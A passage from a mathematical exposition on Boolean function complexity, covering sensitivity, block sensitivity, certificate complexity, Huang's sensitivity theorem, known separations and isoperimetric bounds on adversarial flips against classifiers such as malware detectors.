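The saving cannot be much larger than this. For an approximating polynomial, the averaged p lies between −1/3 and 4/3 at whole numbers and rises by at least 1/3 between k = 0 and k = 1. The calculation in step 4 then gives t ≤ 6d², so bs(f) ≤ 6 · adeg(f)². AND on r bits has block sensitivity r, so its approximate degree is at least √(r/6). Since f contains an AND of r(x) bits around every input x,

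r(x) ≤ 6 · adeg(f)².

So if a degree-3 polynomial approximates a classifier to within 1/3 on every string, no input to that classifier has a flip distance above 54.

### Huang's theorem

All these results concern flip distance and block sensitivity. Nisan and Szegedy ended their paper by asking whether sensitivity, which counts only single flips, could be far smaller than block sensitivity. The question stayed open for about thirty years. Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov (2010) reported in *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* that the best bound on block sensitivity at the time was exponential in sensitivity, which allowed a function of sensitivity 20 to have more than a billion disjoint sensitive blocks at one input.

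Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, settled the question by proving that

s(f) ≥ √deg(f).

Aaronson writes in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved* that Huang had worked on the problem on and off since 2012, and that the proof takes about a page and a half. Huang first turns the statement into one about corners of a cube, then proves the new statement with a matrix.

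If we choose a longest term in the polynomial of f and set every variable outside it to 0, that term remains, so the restricted function has the same degree as f. Its sensitivity is no higher than that of f. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for functions of n bits with degree n.

Such a function cannot agree with parity on exactly half of all strings. The function f is the sum of products, one for each string v with f(v) = 1, where each product equals 1 at v and 0 elsewhere. For v = 110, the product is x₁x₂(1 − x₃). When multiplied out, each product contains the term x₁x₂…xₙ, with coefficient 1 if v has an even number of zeros and −1 if it has an odd number. The coefficient of x₁x₂…xₙ in f is therefore, up to sign, the number of odd strings with output 1 minus the number of even strings with output 1. If f agreed with parity on exactly half of all strings, these two numbers would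 be equal and the term would vanish.

Now split the 2ⁿ strings into those where f agrees with parity and those where it disagrees. Two strings that differ in one bit always have different parities. If both are in the same part, f gives them different outputs, and if they are in different parts, f gives them the same output. The sensitivity of f at x is therefore the number of x's neighbours in the same part as x. One part has more than half of all strings, so the theorem follows if

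every set of more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings contains a string with at least √n neighbours in the set.

Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial found this connection in 1992. *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (Karthikeyan, Sinha and Patil, 2019) proves both directions, so a bound for sets of strings is equivalent to a bound for functions. The bound for sets requires more than half of the strings, because the strings with an even number of ones make up exactly half and no two of them are neighbours.

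**The signed matrix.** Let A be a matrix with one row and one column for each of the 2ⁿ strings. The entry for two strings is 0 unless they differ in exactly one bit. If they differ only in bit j, the entry is 1 when an even number of the bits before j are 1, and −1 when that number is odd. For n = 2, this gives the following matrix.

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
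| **01** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **10** | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **11** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Each entry of A² is a sum over the two-step routes from one string to another, where each route contributes the product of its two signs. A string has n routes back to itself, each going out and back along the same edge and contributing 1. Two strings that differ in exactly two bits i < j have two routes between them, one for each order of the flips. The sign for flipping i is the same on both routes, but the sign for flipping j changes with the value of bit i, so the two contributions cancel. Hence A² = nI, where I is the identity matrix. For the table above, the entry of A² for 00 and 11 is 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0, and each diagonal entry is 2. Without the minus sign, the entry for 00 and 11 would be 2.

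An eigenvector of A is a non-zero list v of numbers, one for each string, such that Av = μv for some number μ, called its eigenvalue. Multiplying by A again gives nv = μ²v, so every eigenvalue is √n or −√n. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 0 here, so 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them are √n and the other 2ⁿ⁻¹ are −√n.

Let H be a set of more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings, and delete the rows and columns of all other strings from A. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, deleting a row and the matching column from a symmetric matrix leaves a matrix whose k-th largest eigenvalue is at least the (k+1)-th largest of the original. After at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such deletions, the largest eigenvalue is therefore at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest eigenvalue of A, which is √n.

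Shalev Ben-David pointed out in a comment on Aaronson's post that the proof doesn't need Cauchy's theorem. The eigenvectors of A with eigenvalue √n, together with the zero vector, form a space of dimension 2ⁿ⁻¹. Requiring a vector v in this space to be 0 on every string outside H imposes at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 linear equations. There are fewer equations than dimensions, so some non-zero v satisfies them all.

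Let v be an eigenvector of the smaller matrix with eigenvalue μ ≥ √n, and let u be the string in H where the absolute value of v is largest. By the definition of an eigenvector, μvᵤ is the result of adding or subtracting the values of v at u's neighbours in H. Each of these values is at most |vᵤ| in absolute value, so u must have at least μ ≥ √n neighbours in H, which completes the proof.

For n = 2, let H be the set of 00, 01 and 10. The list v = (√2, 1, 1, 0) is 0 at 11, and multiplying it by the matrix gives (2, √2, √2, 0), which is √2 · v. The largest value in v is at 00, which has two neighbours in H. The function that agrees with parity exactly on H is OR. It outputs 0 at 00 and 1 at the other three inputs, so both bits are sensitive at 00.

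Together with bs(f) ≤ deg(f)², the theorem gives

bs(f) ≤ s(f)⁴.

At sensitivity 20, the limit on disjoint sensitive blocks is now 160,000. Rubinstein's function shows that some gap between the two measures is unavoidable. The new bound also adds sensitivity to a group of related measures. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) lists them, including certificate complexity, degree, approximate degree and decision tree depth. If any of these measures is large, all the others are at least some fixed root of it, up to a constant factor.

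### A function with no sensitivity to spare

The square root in Huang's theorem cannot be improved. Consider

f = (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄).

Its polynomial is (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(x₃ + x₄ − x₃x₄), which contains the term x₁x₂x₃x₄, so its degree is 4. If the output is 1, a bit is sensitive only if it is the sole 1 in its pair, so at most two bits are sensitive, one per pair. If exactly one pair is 00, the output is 0 and only the two bits of that pair are sensitive. If both pairs are 00, no single flip changes the output. The sensitivity is therefore 2, the square root of the degree. With k groups of k bits in place of two pairs, the degree is k² and the sensitivity is k.

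This function illustrates the proof. It disagrees with parity on nine of the 16 strings, one more than half. Eight of the nine form a ring in which each string has two neighbours: 1000, 1010, 0010, 0110, 0100, 0101, 0001, 1001 and back to 1000. The ninth, 1111, has no neighbour in the set. *Tools and Sensitivity* gives the same arrangement as the solution to a colouring puzzle on the four-dimensional cube.

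For lopsided functions there is a sharper bound. Let s₀ be the largest sensitivity among inputs with output 0, and s₁ the largest among inputs with output 1. Laplante, Naserasr and Sunny (2020), in *Sensitivity Lower Bounds from Linear Dependencies*, proved that

deg(f) ≤ s₀ · s₁.

A small change to the last step of Huang's proof shows this. Take the eigenvector v, and let u be the string where v is largest in size among the strings in H with output 0. Applying the matrix twice multiplies vᵤ by at least n. The result is also a signed sum of the entries of v at the ends of two-step routes from u within H. Neighbours in H have opposite outputs, so each route goes from output 0 to output 1 and back to 0. There are at most s₀ · s₁ such routes, and none ends at an entry larger in size than vᵤ, so s₀ · s₁ ≥ n. Laplante and colleagues also show that there are two inputs, one flip apart and with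 opposite outputs, whose sensitivities have a product of at least the degree.

For a detector that flags an app only when all 100 suspicious features are present, s₁ is 100 and s₀ is 1. Their product, 100, equals the degree, whereas Huang's inequality alone would allow a degree of up to 10,000.

Huang's argument also limits how much lower the degree can be when a polynomial only has to approximate f. In *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem*, Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) study the matrix that has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring strings with different outputs. They call its largest eigenvalue λ(f) the spectral sensitivity. Huang's proof shows that deg(f) ≤ λ(f)², and λ(f) is never larger than s(f). For AND on n bits, λ is only √n although the sensitivity is n. Aaronson and colleagues proved that λ(f) is at most a constant times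 adeg(f), so deg(f) is at most a constant times adeg(f)². Earlier work by Nisan, Szegedy and others had given only a sixth power. The square is the best possible, because AND has degree n and approximate degree of order √n.

A classifier f may also have a simple formula as a ratio p/q of two polynomials. Nisan and Szegedy relayed Lance Fortnow's question of whether such a ratio can have much lower degree than f. Computational Complexity's *Rational Functions Solved!* (2026) reports a proof that if p and q have degree at most d, some decision tree computes f by reading at most 2d⁴ bits. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree*, by Kothari, Kovacs-Deak and colleagues, bounds deg(f) by d³, up to logarithmic factors. Flip distance has a simpler bound, r(x) ≤ d. If f(x) = 0, then p is zero on all but one of the 2ʳ settings of the smallest sensitive block, so its degree must be at least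 r. If f(x) = 1, the same argument applies to q − p.

### The cost of having no fragile input

A designer might try to avoid fragile inputs by keeping the sensitivity low everywhere. *Smooth Boolean Functions are Easy* (Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues, 2016) shows that few functions have this property. If f has sensitivity s, the majority output among any 2s + 1 neighbours of a string x equals f(x). Otherwise, at least s + 1 single-bit flips would change the output at x, but a function with sensitivity s allows at most s.

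Suppose we know the outputs of f on all strings with at most 2s ones. A string with 2s + 1 ones has 2s + 1 neighbours with one fewer 1, and the majority output among them is its output. We can then do the same for strings with 2s + 2 ones, and continue up to the all-ones string. The outputs within 2s flips of 00…0 therefore determine every output of a function with sensitivity s, and the same argument works around any other string. On 100 bits with sensitivity 2, about 4.1 million outputs determine all 1.3 × 10³⁰.

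Such a function must also be independent of most bits in a very long input. Gopalan and colleagues cite a 1982 theorem by Simon that a function of sensitivity s depends on at most s · 4ˢ bits. A classifier that uses every feature in the Android competition therefore has an input where flipping any one of at least nine bits changes the output.

In return, low sensitivity protects every input against random errors. If we flip n/(10s) bits one after another, choosing each at random from all n, each flip changes the output with probability at most s/n, because at most s bits would change it at any step. The probability that the output ever changes is therefore at most 1/10. With a million bits and sensitivity 10, the output stays the same through 10,000 random flips with probability at least 0.9, whatever the starting input, although an attacker who chooses the bits can change it with at most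 ten flips.

### One fragile input, not a typical one

Huang's theorem guarantees at least one input with at least √deg(f) sensitive bits, but it doesn't show how common such inputs are. AND on 100 bits has degree 100, so the theorem guarantees an input with at least ten sensitive bits, yet only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs have any. For a malware detector, the fragile input may be a combination of features that no working app could have.

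The proof also works only if f is defined on all 2ⁿ strings, because it compares the sizes of two parts of the whole cube. If the inputs are limited to 101-bit strings in which at least 60 bits agree, majority has no sensitive bit at any of them, even though its degree on the full cube is 101. A theorem about the full cube therefore does not show that a classifier is fragile on natural inputs, which may be a tiny part of the cube.

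Nor does a fragile input have to be a mistake, as the classifier that computes parity perfectly shows.

### The degree of a score is not the degree of the output

The bound r(x) ≤ deg(f) can fail if deg(f) is replaced by the degree of a threshold classifier's score. Majority on 101 bits, for example, compares the score x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₁ with a cut-off of 50. This score has degree 1, so the bound would place every input one flip from the other answer, but the all-ones string is 51 flips away.

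The degree in the theorems is that of the polynomial that equals the output, 0 or 1, on every string. For majority on an odd number of bits n, this degree is n, because the term containing all n variables has a nonzero coefficient. Among strings with output 1, some have an even number of ones and some have an odd number, and the coefficient is the difference between these two counts, up to sign. On three bits, the counts are three and one, and the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ is −2. On 101 bits, the counts differ by the number of ways to choose 50 items from 100, about 10²⁹, so the degree is 101. The degree stays high for other cut-offs too, since Nisan and Szegedy note that every non-constant function that depends only on the number of ones has degree at least n/2.

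The same caution applies to the DREBIN malware detector, whose score has degree 1, and to a neural network whose score is a low-degree polynomial, because thresholding the score can raise the degree as high as n.

A low-degree score does limit robustness if it also separates the two classes by a wide gap. Suppose a score of degree d stays between 0 and 1 on all strings, and the lowest score with output 1 exceeds the highest score with output 0 by γ. Restrict the score to a smallest sensitive block at x and average over orderings, as in the proof by Nisan and Szegedy. The averaged score changes by at least γ at the last flip, and the calculation in step 4 gives

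r(x) ≤ d²(1 + 1/γ).

With d = 1 and a gap γ of 1/3, no input is more than four flips from the other answer. This limit doesn't apply to majority because its gap is much smaller. Its score, as a fraction of ones, is at most 50/101 on one side of the cut-off and at least 51/101 on the other, so γ is 1/101 and the bound is 102 flips.

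## How far apart can these measures be?

The theorems so far limit each measure to a fixed power of the others, but those limits still allow large gaps between the measures. For a function with sensitivity 20, they allow up to 160,000 disjoint sensitive blocks at one input, while Rubinstein's function with that sensitivity has 200.

The table gives two exponents for each pair of measures. The first is the highest that a known family of functions reaches, and the second is the highest that the proved bounds allow. Both ignore constant and logarithmic factors. For example, certificate complexity grows like s³ in some families, and it never grows faster than s⁵, because C(f) ≤ bs(f) · s(f) and bs(f) ≤ s(f)⁴.

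| Measures | Reached | Allowed | Meaning for an attacker or a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| bs against s | above 2 | 4 | Even if no input has more than s single-flip attacks, some input may have more than s² disjoint attacks of several bits. |
| C against s | 3 | 5 | A defender of such a classifier may have to lock about s³ bits to guarantee an output. |
| C against deg | 2 | 3 | At degree d, guaranteeing an output may take about d² locked bits. |
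| C against adeg | 4 | 4 | If a polynomial of degree d only approximates the classifier, it may take about d⁴ locked bits. |
| s or bs against deg | 1.63 | 2 | At degree d, an attacker may have d^1.63 disjoint attacks at one input, but never more than d². |
| deg against s | 2 | 2 | A defender who keeps the sensitivity at s is limited to classifiers of degree s² or less. |
| deg against adeg | 2 | 2 | If a polynomial of degree d approximates the classifier, the exact degree is at most about d², and so is every flip distance. |

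The previous section settled the last two rows.

### Turning one example into an exponent

Establishing an exponent requires an infinite family of functions, because a constant factor could account for a large gap in a single function. Composition turns one example into such a family by feeding the outputs of copies of the function into another copy, as in the proof of bs(f) ≤ deg(f)².

The three-bit function that outputs 1 unless all its bits are equal has degree 2 and sensitivity 3. Composing it with itself gives a function of nine bits. At the all-zeros string, flipping any one bit changes the output of one inner copy from 0 to 1, which changes the output of the outer copy, so the sensitivity is 9. The degree also multiplies, from 2 to 4. With k levels, the degree is 2ᵏ and the sensitivity s is 3ᵏ. Since 3 is about 2^1.58, s is about deg^1.58 at every level.

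Kushilevitz found a better starting function, with six bits, sensitivity 6 and degree 3. Epoch AI's *Degree vs. Sensitivity for Boolean Functions* gives its polynomial, which is the sum of the six variables, minus all 15 products of two variables, plus ten of the 20 products of three. The ten triples are 125, 126, 134, 136, 145, 234, 235, 246, 356 and 456, and every pair of variables lies in exactly two of them.

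With this choice of triples, the polynomial equals 0 or 1 on every string. For example, any four bits include six pairs and exactly two of the triples, so when four bits are 1, the value is 4 − 6 + 2 = 0.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 for the ten triples, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At 000000, flipping any one bit changes the output. With k levels, the function has degree 3ᵏ and sensitivity 6ᵏ, so s = deg^1.63. At three levels, a polynomial of degree 27 computes a function of 216 bits, and flipping any one of them at the all-zeros string changes the output. The upper bound on sensitivity for degree 27 is 27² = 729.

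A higher exponent requires a better starting function. A degree-4 function of ten bits, all of them sensitive at one input, would give an exponent of 1.66. In a 2021 preprint, Proskurin worked out, for each number of ones, what share of the strings with that many ones such a function would have to map to 1, but nobody has found one. Attempts to build one with cyclic or similar symmetry lead to contradictions, so if one exists, it is probably very irregular. In November 2026, Epoch AI still listed any improvement on 1.63 as unsolved.

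Composing a single function with itself can't raise the exponent to 2. That would require a function of degree 2 or more with bs(f) = deg(f)², but *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* rules this out by proving that bs(f) is at most about 0.82 · deg(f)² + 1. A quadratic gap, if there is one, must come from a series of different functions.

### More disjoint attacks than the square of the sensitivity

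In Rubinstein's function, which has bs = s²/2, any two of the patterns that make a group fire differ in four positions. Three would be enough to ensure that a group that is not firing has at most one sensitive bit, because two patterns that are each one flip away from the same group can differ in at most two positions.

The patterns can therefore leave some bits free. Arrange the three pairs of a six-bit group in a circle. Let each pattern require 11 in one pair, 00 in the next pair and a 0 in the first bit of the remaining pair. Any two patterns conflict in exactly three positions, and each fixes only five bits. An OR of five such groups has sensitivity 5, and its all-zeros string has 15 disjoint sensitive blocks, one for each pair. Rubinstein's 36-bit function needs sensitivity 6 to reach 18. With longer groups, this saving gives

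bs(f) = ⅔s(f)² − ⅓s(f),

the separation of Ambainis and Sun (2011), in *New separation between s(f) and bs(f)*. At sensitivity 20 it gives 260 disjoint attacks instead of Rubinstein's 200.

The constant ⅔ matters because a single function with bs(f) > s(f)² would give an exponent above 2 when composed with itself repeatedly. Composing a function with itself at most squares its sensitivity and at least squares its block sensitivity (after relabelling bits and outputs so that the input with the most blocks is the all-zeros string, with output 0).

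"A superquadratic separation of sensitivity and block sensitivity" broke that barrier in October 2026. It is part of the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a large set of proofs by an unreleased OpenAI model. In a superquadratic separation, the ratio of bs to s² grows without limit over a family of functions, so some function f in the family has bs(f) > s(f)². Composing f with itself repeatedly then gives an exponent above 2. The upper bound on the exponent is still 4.

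Locking some features at fixed values can also affect single-flip attacks and larger disjoint attacks differently. If a defender locks every bit except the s bits that are sensitive at the worst input, all s single-flip attacks can remain. Nalli, Polisetty and Sarma (2026), in *On Condensation of Block Sensitivity, Certificate Complexity and the AND (and OR) Decision Tree Complexity*, prove that larger disjoint attacks may not survive such locking. One version of their function, a relative of Rubinstein's, has 10,000 bits and 1,000 disjoint ten-bit attacks at the all-zeros string. Their argument shows that if a defender locks all but 1,000 of the bits, at most 300 disjoint attacks remain at any input, whichever bits and values the defender chooses.

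### Short certificates for 1, long certificates for 0

*Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (Pabbaraju, 2026) gives the largest known gaps for certificates. It starts with an OR of terms. Each term requires certain bits to be 1 and certain others to be 0, and no input satisfies two terms. When the output is 1, the bits of the one satisfied term are a certificate. A certificate for output 0 has to exclude every term, which can take many more bits.

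The formula has m groups of m bits, so m = 100 gives 10,000 bits. It then has one term for each way to choose a group and 50 of its bits. The term requires those 50 bits to be 1, the other 50 bits in the group to be 0, and a few bits in each of the other groups to be 0.

At the all-zeros string the output is 0. A certificate there must include at least one bit from every set of 50 bits in every group, since an attacker could otherwise set 50 bits outside the certificate to 1 and satisfy a term. It therefore needs at least 51 bits per group, or 5,100 in total. But at most 200 attacks can be disjoint, two per group, with each flipping 50 bits. Fixing one bit from each of those 200 sets would not stop an attacker, who could choose a different 50 bits in the same group.

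Two terms from the same group always contradict each other, because they divide the group into ones and zeros differently. The zeros required in other groups rule out the remaining combinations:

1. For each pair of groups, rank the bits of each group from 1 to 100 at random.
2. For a term in one group, find the best rank among its 50 chosen bits. The term also requires a 0 at every bit of the other group with that rank or a better one.
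3. Take two terms, one from each group, and compare their best-ranked chosen bits. The better-ranked of these two bits must be 1 for its own term and 0 for the other term, so no input satisfies both. In a tie, this is true of both bits.

Each term corresponds to a choice of half its group, so its best rank is usually 1 or 2 and averages about 2. A typical term fixes 100 bits in its own group and about 200 elsewhere. Pabbaraju proves that the rankings can be chosen so that every term fixes at most a constant multiple of m bits, while the certificate at the all-zeros string has more than m²/2 bits.

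This also gives the quadratic gap between certificates and degree. Each input satisfies at most one term, so the OR of the terms equals the sum of their products, and the degree is at most the length of the longest term.

To get the cubic gap with sensitivity, Pabbaraju uses a method by Ben-David, Hatami and Tal. It starts with a function that reads three strings and outputs 1 only if all three satisfy the same term. Let u be the length of the longest term. When the output is 0, at most one flip can change it, because a flip can do so only if two of the strings already satisfy the same term and the third misses it by exactly one bit. When the output is 1, at most 3u bits are sensitive. An OR of 3u copies of this function therefore has sensitivity at most 3u. Certifying that the OR is 0 requires certifying that every copy is 0, which takes on the order of u² bits for each of the 3u copies.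 So C is of order s³. Balodis and colleagues had earlier come within a factor of log⁶ n of both the quadratic and the cubic gap.

The fourth-power gap with approximate degree requires a function that is easy to approximate but hard to certify. Pabbaraju extends the input with about m² slots, each of which can hold a description of a satisfied term, and with pointers from the original bits to the slots. The new function outputs 1 if some slot correctly describes the term that the original bits satisfy and the right pointer leads to that slot. The pointers ensure that at most one slot can meet both conditions.

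Checking a slot takes about m small tests, all of which must succeed. As with AND in the previous section, a polynomial of degree about √m, up to logarithmic factors, can approximate the result. Adding the polynomials for all slots does not raise the degree. But a certificate for output 0 at the all-zeros string needs about m² bits. A smaller one would leave a slot and enough bits in some group untouched for an attacker to satisfy a term and describe it. Since m² is the fourth power of √m, this matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Pabbaraju developed various ideas for the paper in long exchanges with ChatGPT and Codex.

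### Functions with small gaps

These constructions are elaborate, and many simpler functions have almost no gap. Symmetric functions, which depend only on the number of ones in the input, are an example. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Sensitivity and Block Sensitivity of Elementary Symmetric Boolean Functions of Arbitrary Degree*, cite a result by Mittal, Nair and Patro that C(f) ≤ 2s(f) and bs(f) ≤ 1.5s(f) for every non-constant symmetric function. They add that bs(f) can exceed s(f) only if C(f) exceeds bs(f).

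They also give exact formulas for the elementary symmetric functions, each of which is the XOR of all products of d different input bits. If d is odd, every bit is sensitive at some input, so s = bs = C = n. For d = 6 on 13 bits, the output is 1 exactly when six or seven bits are 1, and the three measures differ:

- The sensitivity is 8. With five ones, for example, turning any of the eight 0s into a 1 changes the output.
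- The block sensitivity is 9. With six ones, removing any of them changes the output, and so does adding two more. The seven 0s contain three disjoint pairs, which makes 6 + 3 = 9 blocks.
- The certificate complexity is 12. To guarantee that the number of ones is six or seven, one must fix six 1s and six 0s.

A rotation-symmetric function gives the same output when its input bits are rotated around a ring. *Block Sensitivity and Certificate Complexity of Rotation Symmetric Boolean Functions* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studies XORs of products of bits at fixed spacings around the ring. The XOR of all products of two neighbouring bits on a ring of six has s = 4 and bs = C = 5, a pattern that fully symmetric functions cannot have. For products of d neighbouring bits, with d even and at least 4, block sensitivity stays close to n on long rings. For example, it is 998 when d = 4 and n = 1,000. The gap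 between bs and s is small in these families because every measure is high, and it can grow without limit only as d increases.

For monotone functions, s, bs and C are equal. A function is monotone if turning a 0 into a 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, as in a malware detector where adding a feature never changes the verdict from malicious to benign. Nalli and colleagues credit the equality to Nisan's 1989 paper. To prove it, take an input x with output 1 and turn 1s into 0s until changing any remaining 1 would change the output. Call the resulting string y. Its 1s are all sensitive, and they are a certificate for x because any string that contains them has output 1. So C(f,x) ≤ s(f,y). The same argument works for inputs with output 0 if we swap the roles of 0 and 1. Hence C(f) ≤ s(f), and since s(f) ≤ bs(f) ≤ C(f) always holds, all three are equal.

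The equality also holds for every threshold classifier, including DREBIN. If a feature has a negative weight, we can record its absence instead of its presence, which makes the weight positive and leaves s, bs and C unchanged. These measures can therefore differ only if some feature counts towards "malicious" in some apps and towards "harmless" in others.

However, the three measures are equal only when each is taken at its own worst input. They can differ at a given input, as they do for majority at 11111, so testing one app by flipping one bit at a time can miss every attack even when the detector is monotone.

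Monotonicity also narrows most of the gaps with degree. At an input with output 1 and s sensitive bits, those bits are all 1s, and changing one or more of them to 0 makes the output 0. With the other bits fixed, the function is the AND of s bits, so its degree is at least s. The argument for output 0 is similar. For monotone functions, C(f) is therefore at most deg(f), and at most 6 · adeg(f)² by the bound for AND in the previous section. The gap between degree and sensitivity remains quadratic, because (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) and its larger versions are monotone.

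## How many flips does a typical input need?

The measures compared so far describe a function's worst input, which may be just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. For a uniformly random input, the flip distance depends mainly on how common each output is. For AND, whose output is almost always 0, the average distance is about n/2. When both outputs are common, a random input is rarely more than about √n flips from an input with the other output, whatever the classifier.

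### Harper's theorem

A Hamming ball is the set of all strings within a given number of flips of one string, its centre. For example, the strings with at most k ones form the ball of radius k around 00…0. In 1966 Lawrence Harper proved that among all sets of a given size, Hamming balls have the fewest strings within one flip of the set. If no ball has the right size, a ball plus part of the next layer has the fewest. Applying the theorem repeatedly gives the same result for any number of flips.

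Majority and the dictator both output 1 on 16 of the 32 five-bit strings. For majority, these 16 strings form a ball around 11111, and 26 strings are in the ball or one flip away from it. For the dictator, all 32 strings are in its set of 16 or one flip away from it.

Suppose a set A contains a share p of all strings. The ball of the same size consists of the strings with at most k ones, for some k, and r flips extend it to the strings with at most k + r ones. The share of strings within r flips of A is therefore at least the share with at most k + r ones. The number of ones in a random string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, and for large n it closely follows a normal distribution. In nearly all strings, the number of ones is within a few multiples of √n of the mean, so flipping a few multiples of √n bits extends a ball from 1% of all strings to 99%.

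Suppose a classifier is balanced, meaning it gives each output on half of the strings. A distance of √n is two standard deviations, so on long inputs at most about 2.3% of all strings have output 0 and are more than √n flips from any string with output 1. The same bound holds with the outputs exchanged, so √n flips are enough to change the output for about 95% of inputs or more.

Among balanced classifiers on an odd number of bits, majority has the largest possible mean flip distance. The mean of r(x) is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2, …, of the share of strings with r(x) > k. A string has r(x) > k when it lies more than k flips from the other class, and by Harper's theorem the share of such strings is largest when both classes are balls. Majority's classes are balls around 11…1 and 00…0, so it reaches this maximum for every k. Its mean flip distance is about √(n/2π) + ½, or 11.7 on 784 bits.

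According to *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (2018), exact Hamming balls are the only sets of their sizes that attain Harper's minimum. Majority is therefore the only balanced classifier with this mean flip distance, apart from versions that swap 0 and 1 in some of the bits. Keevash and Long (2018) proved in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube* that sets that nearly attain the minimum must also resemble balls.

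### From a 1% error to a 50% error

Diochnos and colleagues applied Harper's theorem to the set of strings that a classifier gets wrong. Under their error-region definition, an attack succeeds if it moves the input into this set. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, then for large n an attacker can raise this to 50% by flipping fewer than 1.17√n bits per string.

A grid of 28 × 28 black and white pixels has n = 784 bits. A random string of 784 bits has 392 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 14, and about 1% of strings have at most 359 ones. If a classifier is wrong on exactly those strings, flipping up to 33 bits can cause an error on any string with at most 392 ones, which is just over half of all strings. Any other error set of the same size can be reached from at least as many strings, so 33 flips are enough to raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50%. About 65 flips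 raise it to 99%. Diochnos and colleagues also proved that, for every n, 1.52√n flips are enough to raise the error from 1% to 50%.

Higher accuracy helps only a little. A classifier that errs on one string in a million, instead of one in a hundred, raises the number of flips needed to reach a 50% error from 33 to about 67. In general, if the error set has probability p, then half of all strings are within

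√(n · ln(1/p) / 2)

flips of it. The formula applies to any set of strings, including the class with the rarer output. For AND, p is 2⁻ⁿ and the formula gives 0.59n, close to the true n/2.

A classifier is hardest to attack when its errors form a ball. If its errors are instead a random 1% of all strings, more than 99.9% of inputs have an error among their 784 neighbours, so one flip is enough.

The result does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, since its error set is empty. It also covers only random strings, and Diochnos and colleagues note that their bounds do not extend to the distributions images come from.

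### Other distributions

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) extended the argument in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* to spaces where it isn't known which sets of a given probability have the fewest inputs near them. They used the concentration function α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least ½, and proved that if a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within distance b of an error.

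The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at most half of the inputs lie within b of an error, and let S be the set of remaining inputs. S has probability at least ½, so all but a share α(b) of inputs lie within b of S. The error set has probability greater than α(b), so some error lies within b of a point in S. This contradicts the definition of S, whose points are all farther than b from every error. Once the attacker can reach an error from more than half of the inputs, a second round of changes makes this possible from nearly all of them.

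In many spaces, α(b) falls as fast as e^(−b²/n), up to constants, so the attacker again needs only on the order of √n changes. These spaces include random permutations, some spaces of real-valued inputs, and all product distributions. In a product distribution, the positions are independent, but each can have its own probabilities and more than two possible values.

There is also a short direct proof for product distributions. Let d(x) be the number of changes that take x to the nearest error, and let a be its mean. Changing one position alters d by at most 1, so by McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that d is at least b below its mean is at most e^(−2b²/n). Since d = 0 exactly on the error set, setting b = a shows that the error rate p is at most e^(−2a²/n). Rearranging gives a ≤ √(n · ln(1/p) / 2), the same formula as for uniform bits. At an error rate of 1%, the mean distance to an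 error is at most 1.52√n for every product distribution.

This limit is of little use for sparse data. Grosse and colleagues used 545,333 Android features, for which 1.52√n is about 1,120 flips. Yet the average app had only 48 ones, so fewer than 100 flips turn one typical app into another. If the features were independent, we could replace n with the sum of their variances, which is at most 48. The mean distance for a class with probability ½ would then be at most seven flips. But app features depend on one another, so neither bound applies to real apps.

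The training set can also be treated as the input. If its m examples are drawn independently, they form a string of m positions from a product distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that if the trained classifier already has a modest probability of some failure, such as misclassifying one chosen input, an attacker can make that failure almost certain by replacing about √m examples, up to logarithmic factors. The replacements all have correct labels.

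These theorems show that nearby errors exist. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that, for product distributions, an attacker can also find them in polynomial time. Their attacker needs only order √n changes if the initial error rate is a constant. Roughly, it goes through the positions in order and estimates, by sampling the rest, how likely the finished string is to be an error. It makes a change only where this raises the likelihood noticeably. The attacker doesn't need to know how the classifier works, but it must be able to query both the classifier and the true labels. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) reduced the number of changes to the best possible order.

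### Average sensitivity

The influence of bit i is the share of strings on which flipping that bit changes the output. The average sensitivity, the mean of s(f,x) over random strings, is also called total influence because it equals the sum of the influences of all n bits.

The average sensitivity has a simple formula if bits and outputs take the values 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. Each classifier still has exactly one multilinear polynomial, now called its Fourier expansion, and its degree is the same as before. For majority on three bits, the expansion is

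½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Let f̂(S) be the coefficient of the term whose variables form the set S. O'Donnell (2012) derives the formula in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*:

average sensitivity = the sum of |S| · f̂(S)² over all sets S.

Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every term that contains xᵢ, so these terms add up to half the difference between the outputs before and after the flip. Their sum is 1 or −1 where the flip changes the output and 0 elsewhere, so the mean of its square is the influence of bit i. The product of two different terms averages to 0 over all strings, so this mean is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain xᵢ. Adding up the influences of all the bits therefore counts each squared coefficient once for every variable in its term.

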